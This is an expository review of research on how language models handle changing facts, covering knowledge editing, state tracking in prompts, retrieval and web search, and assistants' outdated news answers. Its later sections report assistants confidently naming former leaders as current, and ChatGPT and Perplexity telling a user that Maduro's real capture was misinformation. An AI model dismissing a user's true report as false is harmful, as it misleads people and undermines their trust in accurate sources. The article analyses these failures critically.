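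A description of the event can make clear which beliefs to keep. "Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May" rules out that Francis is still alive and gives no reason to think he resigned. Because it describes a change, it also leaves every dated belief about earlier years in place. ATOKE's questions about the previous holder test whether those beliefs survive an edit.

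The EvEdit benchmark uses GPT-3.5 to turn invented facts into short stories. In one, the musician Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and is preparing a piano concert for 2025. The questions include which instrument she played until 2023 (the violin), which she is focusing on now (the piano) and how many hours a day she practised ("I don't know", because the story doesn't include this).

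Liu and colleagues used an automatic measure, from 0 to 1, to score how consistent a model's answers were with an event. On questions the event could answer, the unedited Llama-2 7B chat model scored 0.35. Splitting one event into triples and editing them into the model with ROME or MEMIT did not improve the score (0.34). Putting the event in the prompt raised it to 0.74, but it fell to 0.50 when the prompt contained 59 events.

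Self-Edit, the paper's own method, scored 0.52 for both one event and 59. The model writes questions about the event, answers them with the event in view, and then trains on the results, reciting the event before each answer. Some of these training answers contain invented details. In the printed example, the model adds that Yasuda had played the violin professionally for ten years, which the event doesn't mention. Self-Edit was also poor at recognising unanswerable questions, with an F1 score of about 0.3. The paper reports no separate score for questions about the past, so it isn't clear whether the method preserves old facts any better than it adds new ones.

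### Events that change several facts at once

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lists which facts each kind of event changes. Its benchmark, ELKEN, has 841 invented events with 6,449 factual questions, about half inside the event's scope and half outside it. If Lionel Messi moves from Inter Miami to Inter Milan, his club, league and coach change, while facts the transfer doesn't affect should stay the same. Inter Miami's captain becomes "unknown" because Messi was captain and the event doesn't name a successor.

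GPT-4 with the event in the prompt did best. It answered 73.5% of in-scope questions correctly, but got every in-scope question right for only 39% of events. Its answers to out-of-scope questions stayed the same in just 57% of cases. It was right on 80% of in-scope questions with a named answer and 64% of those where the answer should become "unknown". It also often failed to combine the event with other facts it had stored. When a question needed such a fact, GPT-4 could recall the fact 96% of the time but answered the question correctly only 62% of the time.

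Three smaller models fine-tuned directly on the event descriptions answered only 2% to 5% of in-scope questions correctly. Peng and colleagues didn't test methods like ROME, which can't take an event as input. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) later tested weight-editing methods on ELKEN and found that most did poorly on single events and failed almost completely when edits were made in sequence. SCR, which supplies the new information in the prompt, did best in nearly every setting.

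ELKEN includes deaths, acquisitions and the closing of organisations only in its training portion, so there are no results for them. The template for winning an election, which records the outgoing leader as the *previous* head of state, is also in the training portion. ELKEN has no merger events. The test portion includes resignations, dismissals, marriages and player transfers, but the paper doesn't break down the scores by type.

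This gap is significant because a death would be a demanding test. It ends a person's job, office and marriage at once but does not change their birthplace or any of their past offices. Francis's death also ended the terms of most of the Vatican's department heads, which a model could work out only if it had stored the rule that most of them lose office when a pope dies.

### Whether a few training steps can change a belief

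Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, question whether this kind of training should be expected to work at all. An edit typically takes a few gradient steps to make a new sentence more probable, such as one naming Beyoncé's latest album, much as ordinary next-token training does. But ordinary training uses a fixed body of text, and developers make models more truthful using a fixed set of human judgements. Neither requires a model to fit new information into what it has already stored. So even if a model can hold a coherent set of beliefs, there is little reason to think a few more steps of the same training would revise them rationally.

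Hase and colleagues themselves discuss the best reply to this objection. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative than from noisy ones. Earlier training may therefore have taught the models something about how to learn, including how much weight to give new evidence. In Zhao and Zhu's experiment with fictional biographies, models trained in date order needed fewer steps to learn a changed fact, which offers some further support. But neither result shows that a model works out what follows from the new fact, which is the harder part of the objection to answer.

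Hase and colleagues tested that part in an artificial world where they could calculate the right answer. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on noisy sentences about people and things from Wikidata. Some properties made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their likely occupation. The researchers calculated how much each belief should change after an edit using a Bayesian model, which counted the same sentences and applied the rules of probability.

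The edited model always gave the new fact. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the correct answer only 1% of the time. For example, changing where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", but the model didn't make that inference.

A larger model might do better. This one hadn't learned to use "and", "or" and "not" consistently even before the edits, and Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method. Their experiment is also more about correcting a mistaken fact than recording a change. The Bayesian model treats each edit as strong new evidence about a world that has stayed the same, so learning that Coates studied elsewhere rightly changes the estimate of her whole career. If she had instead enrolled at a new university yesterday,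 the estimate of which jobs she had already held should not change.

### Storing dated versions in an adapter

Developers could also train a model to store each version of a fact with its date, and give it the current time as a separate input. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented facts about people, such as a preference for Boston that later changes to Seattle. The researchers left the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct unchanged and stored the facts in an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. At test time, the model received the question and a clock reading encoded as 31 numbers, with no dates in the text.

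In one version of the method, called FiLM, the clock rescales the model's internal vector *h* as well as shifting it:

*h*′ = *h* + α(γ ⊙ *h* + β).

The clock determines γ and β, α sets the strength of the effect, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The other version only adds a shift. Multiplication could help because the age of a fact is the query time *a* minus the time of writing *b*, and

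sin(*a* − *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* − cos *a* sin *b*.

If *h* contains the time of writing, multiplying it by the clock's numbers can therefore give the fact's age.

In early tests, one adapter recalled 92 of 100 facts. After extra training that rewarded ranking the correct answer higher, adapters gave the new answer the higher probability for times after a change in 95% of 100 pairs, and the old answer the higher probability for times before it in 99%. But these tests used times that had appeared in training and compared only the probabilities of two answers.

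The main test was stricter, requiring the model to write the right answer to both questions in each of 62 pairs, one about a time before a change and one about a time after it. Each question came seven days after the relevant fact was written, and training had excluded all delays from five to nine days.

| Method | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|
| Adapter with FiLM | 0 of 62 |
| Adapter with a shift only | 0 of 62 |
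| Full dated history in the prompt | 59 of 62 |
| Four retrieved records in the prompt | 62 of 62 |

The adapters had learned the facts, so the result is evidence that a model can store both versions of a fact without learning when each applies. However, a score of 0 out of 62 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The score also doesn't show whether the adapters used the clock, because they scored zero with a frozen or shuffled clock too.

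The test covers one small model, three training runs and a single age, and an assistant scored the answers without an independent human check. A simpler search for the right words would have credited each adapter with 11 pairs, but it also accepts answers that list both versions or deny knowing. Siavoshian and colleagues also held fixed a second input that had signalled the order of the facts during training, which may have disadvantaged the adapters. The failure is therefore evidence against these two adapters, but it doesn't show that weights can't hold dated versions of a fact.

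The two prompt-based methods also had help from a program that removed every record written after the date asked about, so the model never had to reject a newer value. In an earlier test, which asked about times used in training, the model with the full history in its prompt got 89% of pairs right with this filter and 25% without it. With retrieved records, the figures were 88% and 9%. Most of the unfiltered failures were on questions about the time before the change. The adapters got 25% and 33% of pairs right in that test, so they did at least as well as the model that had all the dated records in its prompt and no filter.

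## Tracking changes described in the prompt or in retrieved documents

The adapters in Siavoshian and colleagues' experiment stored both versions of a fact without learning when each applied. A change described in the prompt should be easier to handle. The prompt contains every version, so the model doesn't have to recall any of them, and its sentences usually follow the order of events. The model still has to work out which version holds at the point the question asks about.

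For example, an object moves twice in this text:

*The passport is in the desk. Ana moves the passport to the safe. Ben moves the passport to the car. The passport is in the …*

"Desk" holds only until the second sentence and "safe" only until the third, so each has a validity interval measured in sentences instead of dates. To reach "car", a model could keep a running record and overwrite it after each sentence, or it could wait for the question and then look back for the last sentence about the passport. Looking back is riskier because a sentence can move the passport without mentioning it. If Ana's sentence were followed by "Ben puts the safe in the van", a model that searched for "passport" would miss that the passport is now in the van.

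### Early evidence for a running record

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for a record of such changes in BART and T5, two older transformers. They used instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers (Alchemy) and transcripts of a simple adventure game (TextWorld). In one example, a player picks up a key, the only item in a chest. The chest is now empty, although the sentence about the key doesn't mention the chest.

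Researchers fine-tuned language models on texts from Alchemy and TextWorld, then trained a probe on the models' internal vectors to label statements such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or unknown. For T5, the probe labelled every statement about an entity correctly for 75.5% of entities in Alchemy and 96.9% in TextWorld. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start would have given 62.7% and 74.1%. Editing the vectors also changed the generated text in predictable ways, so the models seem to have used some of this information.

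The result doesn't carry over directly to most current models. In Alchemy, the probe found a beaker's final contents in the vectors at its first mention. BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so those vectors can reflect later sentences. Most current models process text in one direction, so the vectors at the first mention can't reflect a later sentence in which someone empties the beaker.

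### Updating along the way or assembling the answer when asked

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied three one-directional models: Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each text places objects in seven boxes, describes up to 12 operations that add, remove or move an object, and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 starts with a peach, and someone adds a watch and moves an apple there from Box 0, the right answer is all three objects.

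If a model kept an updated record of every box, the whole record would be available at the end, whichever box the question named. To look for such a record, the researchers trained probes on CodeLlama's vector at the last word, "the", to predict which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Simpler probes, which only had to detect whether an object was in the box asked about, reached nearly 90% accuracy.

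The 90% accuracy overstates how well the simpler probes work, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes and "no" is usually right. The probes found 63% of the objects actually in the box, and 57% of their "yes" answers were correct. Similar probes at the box numbers in the earlier operation sentences found only 29% of the objects, and 13% of their "yes" answers were correct. So the model seems to gather the information about a box's contents at the last word, after the question has named the box.

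Tang and colleagues concluded that CodeLlama and Llama combine the relevant operations in parallel rather than replaying them in order from layer to layer at that word. If the models replayed them in order, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the researchers found no such sequence.

Linear probes could miss a record that is spread over many tokens or stored in a more complicated form. The study of removal adds a different kind of evidence by including interventions. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a model has to make "jar" a less likely answer. CodeLlama ranked the removed object lower relative to the other objects even when the question was about a different box. Probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence. Erasing this information at the name in early layers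 brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. CodeLlama therefore seems to mark the jar as removed altogether rather than from Box 2 specifically.

The original test texts couldn't expose this shortcut, because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of new texts, 300 of each, in which a removed object should still appear in the answer.

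| Example | Correct answer includes | CodeLlama 13B omits it | Llama 3.1 70B omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | peach | 62% | 1% |

Unlike the second kind, the first is a slightly unfair test, since a reader might suppose that the writer meant Box 3. Erasing the removal mark restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures of these two kinds, but fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures of the third kind, where the model also has to order the removal and the return correctly.

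Changes in people's roles can have the same structure. A director who leaves one company's board may still sit on another's, and Grover Cleveland left the presidency and later returned to it. A mark that meant only "gone" would fail to represent the director's other seat or Cleveland's second term. This is a prediction, because the experiments covered only objects in boxes.

The internal analysis also used prompts without worked examples, and the models did badly on them. Even Llama named exactly the right contents only 26% to 56% of the time, depending on how many operations had affected the box. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right 91% of the time after one operation and 57% after seven. A model that does better may use a different method, especially if it keeps a running record in the text by writing out the contents after each step. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

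### Decoding every state in a story

Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden. The football is now in the garden, although the second sentence doesn't mention it. If she puts it down and leaves, it stays there. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to use Qwen2.5-7B's vectors to recover where every person and object was after each sentence of such stories.

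A decoder trained to predict the objects' locations directly was right 51.5% of the time. Another version predicted where each person was and who held each object, then applied a fixed rule:

- If someone holds the object, its location is the holder's location.
- If nobody holds it, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

This version was right 98.1% of the time, and it recovered the objects' complete history in 82.8% of stories, compared with 1.7% for the direct version.

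Both decoders have their own memory, which carries information from one sentence to the next. In a control experiment, Liu gave the second decoder only the input vectors for each sentence's words, before any of Qwen's layers had processed them, and it scored 98.5%. The decoder can evidently do all the tracking itself, so the 98.1% isn't evidence that Qwen had done any.

A decoder without this memory, which could use only one vector at a time, correctly identified people's locations only 50.9% of the time and the holder of each object 74.6% of the time. Those scores are more consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't keep a complete record of the situation as the text goes on.

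### Words and verb forms that signal a change

Ordinary text often indicates that something stopped being true with just a single word, such as "former", or a verb form, such as "had died". It rarely lists changes as a series of moves.

In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) compared models with people on 798 adjective–noun pairs, using questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?" Six of the adjectives, including "former", "fake" and "counterfeit", often mean that the noun doesn't apply. When a short story settled the answer, the three best models, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral, did about as well as people. Without a story, people often disagreed. Llama 3 70B's probabilities for the five possible answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", were reasonably close to the spread of people's answers for 75% of the pairs.

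The main results combine "former" with the other five adjectives, so they reveal little about change. Whether a former senator is a senator depends on the date, while the answer for a fake watch depends on what counts as a watch. In one printed example with "former", Llama 3 70B wrote a story in which a beach towel was Jack's "former reason" for going to the beach. It then correctly rated a former reason as definitely not a reason, though this is a single case.

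A verb's form can change which period a duration refers to. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (Lu, Jin and Yanaka, 2025) tests sentences such as one saying that Hanako "had already been dead for 3 months" when Taro got his PhD last year. It doesn't follow that "Hanako has already been dead for 3 months", because that sentence measures the time from her death to the moment of speaking. She had been dead for three months when Taro got his PhD, so by now she has been dead for longer.

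English distinguishes these cases with "had", "has" and "will have". Chinese typically uses the same marker, *le*, for all three, and Japanese distinguishes only past from non-past. Lu and colleagues wrote 1,350 sentence pairs in each language about irreversible events, such as dying or graduating, and asked models whether the second sentence followed from the first. The table gives accuracy in Chinese, then Japanese, for three types of pair.

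| First sentence | Second sentence | Follows? | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a time last year, she had been dead for 3 months | She has been dead for 3 months | no | 0% / 0% | 78% / 2% |
| At a time last year, she had been dead for 3 months | She is dead | yes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% |
| At a time next year, she will be dead | She is dead | no | 0% / 0% | 87% / 42% |

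When native speakers judged 30 pairs, the majority agreed with the researchers' label on all of them, even though someone who has been dead for 15 months has, in a sense, also been dead for three months.

Claude had the best overall scores, at 91.5% in Chinese and 76.7% in Japanese, followed by GPT-4 at 80.6% and 72.3%. Because the answer is "no" for 70% of the pairs, always answering "no" would score nearly as well as GPT-4 in Japanese. Lu and colleagues suspect that models tend to accept a second sentence when its words also appear in the first. This tendency would also produce the right answer in the second row, so GPT-4's perfect score there doesn't show that it took into account that death is permanent. In Japanese, however, models also made these mistakes when the verb forms differed, which shared words explain less well. Claude and GPT-4 have both had several successors since these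 tests.

The same problem arises when a search returns an old page. If an article states that someone "has been dead for three months", a model needs the article's date to work out when the person died.

### Retrieval compared with further training

A developer who wants a model to answer questions about events after its training cutoff can train it on the new facts, or retrieve dated documents and put them in the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu and colleagues compared these two approaches and knowledge editing. They extracted 513 dated records from Wikipedia, such as one listing Bernard Arnault as the world's richest person from 28 January 2024. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer.

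| | Facts from before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| ROME edits | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Further training (LoRA) | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| Plain retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

LoRA, which trains an adapter, came fairly close to plain retrieval on questions about one date but did far worse when an answer combined several records, as in "Who were the world's richest people at any point during 2024?" LoRA also lost 11 points on older facts. Edited models were poor at distinguishing between dates. After a series of edits with WISE, a method designed for repeated updates, the model named Elon Musk as the richest person on each of five dates from January to June 2024, although that was correct for only the first and last.

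Plain retrieval lowered the score on older facts even more, from 46% to 11%, because the prompt told the model to use *only* the retrieved facts and the records began in 2024. The drop reflects that instruction, not a loss of stored knowledge. Chronos, the researchers' own retrieval system, lets the model add older facts from its weights. Without that step, Chronos's score on these questions with GPT-4o fell from 64% to 6%.

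Even with clean records, finding the right one takes some care. The records have start dates but no end dates, so the answer for time *t* is the object of the latest record with start ≤ *t*. For 20 August 2025, that is the record from 8 June 2024, when Musk became the richest person again. Chronos ranks records partly by a time score,

exp(−Δ/180),

where Δ is the number of days between the record and the date asked about. Musk's record is 438 days too early and scores 0.09. Larry Ellison's record, from 10 September 2025, is 21 days too late but scores 0.89. The formula treats "before" and "after" alike, so it favours someone who had not yet taken the title. On dates alone, Musk's record still ranks third of seven, and Chronos retrieves four and puts them in date order. The model then has to choose the older record over the one closer in time.

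### Finding the right page and preferring it

The open web is messier than short records with correct dates. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models with web search on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%. The models would probably score higher on ordinary questions, because 64 of the 144 come from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models failed.

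For each wrong answer, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the necessary information. They then asked the model again with only the right pages and, if it answered correctly, once more with the right pages mixed in with the others. From the results, they identified four kinds of failure. The table illustrates each with Harlow Mills, the invented company whose chief executive changed from Ruiz to Cole at the end of 2022.

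| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Bad query | The model searches for "Harlow Mills chief executive 2021" |
| Bad search results | The query is reasonable, but every page returned is from before Cole's appointment |
| Distraction | The model answers "Cole" from the right page alone, but "Ruiz" when older pages are there too |
| Misinterpretation | The model misreads the right page even when it is the only one |

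The first two are failures to find the right page, and they occurred in 28% of the cases GPT-5.4 failed and 23% of those Gemini failed. Distraction or misinterpretation occurred in 89% and 100%, respectively. A case can count in both groups because the researchers added any missing pages and asked again. The larger figures therefore include cases in which the search failed but the model would have answered wrongly even with the right pages.

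So the models more often failed to use the right page than to find it, at least with OpenAI's search tool, which both used in this analysis. With two other search tools, GPT-5.4 scored 41% and 36%, below its 49% with no search. The breakdown doesn't cover those tools, and finding the right page may matter more with them.

To study distraction under fixed conditions, Hu and colleagues gave models the right pages together with different kinds of misleading ones.

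| Pages added to the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same kinds, plus altered pages, with web addresses | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages without web addresses | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by only about six points. A model can usually handle them by relying on the newest page, but this fails when, for instance, the newest page covers only the United States and the question is about the whole world. The altered pages were harder. Some repeated an old article under a new date, and others replaced a name in a correct article with a false one.

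When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. They regard this as a sign that models judge pages by surface features instead of content. But relying on the date is often reasonable, because a page that states only "The chief executive is Ruiz" has nothing else to indicate its age. Relying on the date becomes a weakness when a website puts a new date on an old article.

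Having the model judge each page's relevance and reliability before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% when the set included altered pages with web addresses. With only outdated pages, the score changed little, from 64.6% to 62.5%. The score had less room to rise there, since the model scored only 70.8% with the right pages alone. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the original answer keys, which Hu and colleagues kept and some of which were out of date.

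## How weak tracking of changes makes answers unreliable

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini combine a model's stored knowledge with a search tool that they use only for some questions. An outdated answer can come from either source, and the reader often can't tell which.

### Three assistants that named the wrong pope

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 core questions, chosen from ones audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context and two kinds of bias or opinion.

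One question was "Who is the Pope?" When it was asked, Francis had been dead for more than five weeks, and Leo XIV had been pope for about three weeks.

| Assistant and broadcaster | Date | Answer | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Yle (Finland, in Swedish) | 28 May | Francis | a Yle page and Wikipedia's article about Yle |
| Gemini, NOS (Netherlands) | 29 May | Francis | none |
| Copilot, NOS | 30 May | Francis, with the date of his death | Dutch Wikipedia's article on Francis |

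The citations suggest that the same wrong answer had different causes. Gemini referred the user to the NOS website, so it had probably answered from stored knowledge alone. ChatGPT cited an irrelevant article about a broadcaster. Copilot's answer included the date Francis died but still called him the current pope. That looks like what Hu and colleagues call misinterpretation, where the right information is in the prompt but the model fails to use it. These are only inferences, since outsiders can't see what the assistants did before answering.

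Other answers had similar errors. ChatGPT called Olaf Scholz Germany's chancellor about a month after Friedrich Merz replaced him, and Jens Stoltenberg the head of NATO about eight months after Mark Rutte took over. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. Some outdated information came from old pages. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

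Journalists rated 2,709 answers to core questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The accuracy figure is not a rate of outdated answers, because it also covers invented details and altered quotations. The EBU says only that outdated information was one of the most common issues. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

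An earlier, smaller BBC study examined answers from December 2024. In one, Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister, as Tech.co reports in *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’*. Sturgeon had left office in March 2023 and been succeeded by Humza Yousaf, then John Swinney. A model's training data is more likely to include a change that old, so Copilot may have given the outdated answer even though the model had stored a newer one.

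Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. A drop of that size could be chance, since the rounds included only 362 and 237 answers. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants.

### How one missed change causes further errors

When a model misses a change, the error can affect its whole answer. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT each wrote about Donald Trump's re-election as something that might happen, although he had been back in office since January. Gemini did so while citing a White House page that had the right information. An answer that assumes he has not been re-elected would tend to describe his presidential decisions as plans or campaign promises, even if it never stated who was president.

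The error can also be easy to miss when the name in the answer is correct. A month after Portugal's May 2025 election, Copilot was asked who had won and gave information about the 2024 election. The same centre-right alliance came first both times, so someone who checked only the winner's name could miss that the rest of the answer was about the wrong election.

In October 2025, a longer chain of errors appeared in a conversation about Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation. National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* describes how ChatGPT referred to Francis as the current pope and the user, an employee of the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, pointed out that the pope was Leo XIV. ChatGPT replied that "Pope Leo XIV does not exist". Its explanation amounts to this argument:

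1. A new pope requires a death or resignation, and then a conclave.
2. None of these has happened since Francis's election.
3. So there is no new pope.
4. So anyone who mentions Leo XIV is joking, confused or misinformed.

The first step is correct, and the third follows from the first two. But the second is outdated, so the reply used a correct rule about the papacy to argue against a true report. It also correctly gave the month as October 2025. As in Phan and Nguyen's tests on Vietnamese provinces, a model can have the right date and still answer with facts from an earlier date.

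ChatGPT gave another EWTN employee the correct date of Leo XIV's election, but added that Francis was alive, had resigned for health reasons and was living in the Mater Ecclesiae monastery. This answer would follow if the model combined the fact that Leo XIV is pope with outdated information that Francis is alive. The model may have taken the details from Benedict XVI, who lived in that monastery after he resigned. The employee's question may also have contributed to the error, because it asked about claims that ChatGPT thought Francis wasn't dead.

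Such errors are hard to notice because they agree with one another. Suppose an assistant writes a briefing with ten statements that depend on who runs Harlow Mills, the invented company where Cole succeeded Ruiz. If each statement had an independent 10% chance of being outdated, 65% of briefings would contain an error (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but most of those would name both men, so a careful reader could spot the contradiction. If all ten statements depended on a single recalled name with the same 10% chance of being outdated, 10% of briefings would contain an error. In those, every statement would be about Ruiz, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

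### Missing an event and denying it

A model with a training cutoff in September 2024 can't have stored Maduro's capture in January 2026. It can still give an accurate answer, such as "Maduro was Venezuela's president when my training text ended, and I can't tell whether that has changed." It could also give the outdated answer that Maduro is president. If it answers that reports of his capture are false, it also gives the user a reason to distrust better sources.

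ChatGPT gave the last kind of answer on 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had confused the user, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity rejected the question in similar terms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini didn't make this mistake.

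Perplexity's reply stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was correct on its own. But it also denied that any invasion had taken place and attributed "sensational claims" to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, so few readers would have taken the date as a warning that the answer might be old.

Models sometimes deny that an event happened for reasons other than a missing fact. In June 2025, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts *were* stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, and had returned in March. Gemini called the idea a misconception, answered that no astronauts were *currently* stranded and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It had used a fact about the present to dismiss a question about the past.

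Assistants seldom decline to answer. In the EBU project, they refused only 17 of 3,113 core and custom questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found a larger shift when it asked chatbots about false claims in the news. The chatbots left 31% of the questions unanswered in August 2024 and none in August 2025, when 35% of their answers were wrong. Because the questions concerned false claims, the 35% figure doesn't measure how often assistants give outdated facts. The results do show that chatbots can give many wrong answers if they stop declining questions before they can answer them all reliably.

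One likely cause is the way developers train and test models. OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU quotes, argue that most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one mark and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing is never worse than declining. If a wrong answer instead costs *k* marks, a guess with probability *p* of being right pays only when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

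With *k* = 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This rule wouldn't give the model newer facts, and it would help only if the model's confidence fell as its facts aged. Elbadry and colleagues found that models often give outdated answers with high confidence.

Confident wording matters because many people believe it. In BBC research published alongside the EBU project, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

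### Deciding when to search

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT got the Maduro question wrong because it was inconsistent about when to search the web. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. If the training cutoff were the whole explanation for the earlier answers, ChatGPT should have kept giving them until OpenAI retrained the model.

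This comparison rests on single answers, and by 5 January there was far more coverage to find. OpenAI could also have adjusted the product after WIRED's article. But it is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the correction almost certainly came from search. The pope example also fits this explanation, since ChatGPT found Leo XIV when a National Catholic Register journalist explicitly told it to look him up online.

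That article also assumes that GPT-5 users avoided the error because OpenAI released the model in August 2025, after the papal election. A release date is a poor guide to what a model has stored, since training text usually ends months earlier. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used in January 2026 had a training cutoff of September 2024, before Francis died.

Assistants don't search for every question because searching costs money and delays the answer. An automated routing system decides whether to search based on the prompt and its context, and the companies don't disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that it got fewer computing resources. The question's surprising content may therefore have made a proper search less likely.

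In principle, a system should search when

(chance that the stored answer is outdated) × (cost of an outdated answer) > (cost of searching).

The first term is difficult to estimate without searching. Models can often recognise from the wording of a question about the current holder of an office that the answer changes over time. Sudden events are harder to anticipate from stored facts. For example, nothing in text from 2024 would reveal that US forces were going to capture Maduro in January 2026.

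The question itself is evidence, though. Suppose a system gives the event a 1% chance of having happened since its cutoff, and suppose people are 100 times as likely to ask about it if it did happen. Once someone asks, the chance is

(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 50%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a system should usually search when a question mentions an unfamiliar event. A system that compares the question only with its stored facts instead treats the mismatch as a sign that the user is wrong.

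Always believing the user isn't a solution either, because some questions contain false claims. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions built around false narratives from China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well" (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, August 2026). An assistant that accepted every reported change would do worse on such questions, and could agree that a living person had died or that a current minister had left office. Some models in Phan and Nguyen's test made a related mistake by applying the Vietnamese merger too widely. Before it searches, a model may be unable to distinguish a true recent report from a hoax, because neither matches anything it has stored.

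Even offering a tool doesn't ensure that a model will use it, as Phan and Nguyen found with their date tool.

### Products in the second half of 2026

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran the most relevant recent test, asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), analyses repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots seem to have been Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five listed in a Turkish news report from the same month, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

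Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented old information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a number. A handful of answers to the same question were also clearly inconsistent with each other. An outdated rule about benefits or voting could do more harm than naming a former pope as the current one, because someone might miss a payment or arrive at a polling station without the right document.

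A chatbot can also reject a recent event by assigning it to the past. Full Fact reports that Grok misidentified a video of a London rally crowd, shared by the Metropolitan Police, as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. This error is about a video rather than a stored fact, but it affects users much as denying Maduro's capture does, by making real evidence look like misinformation.

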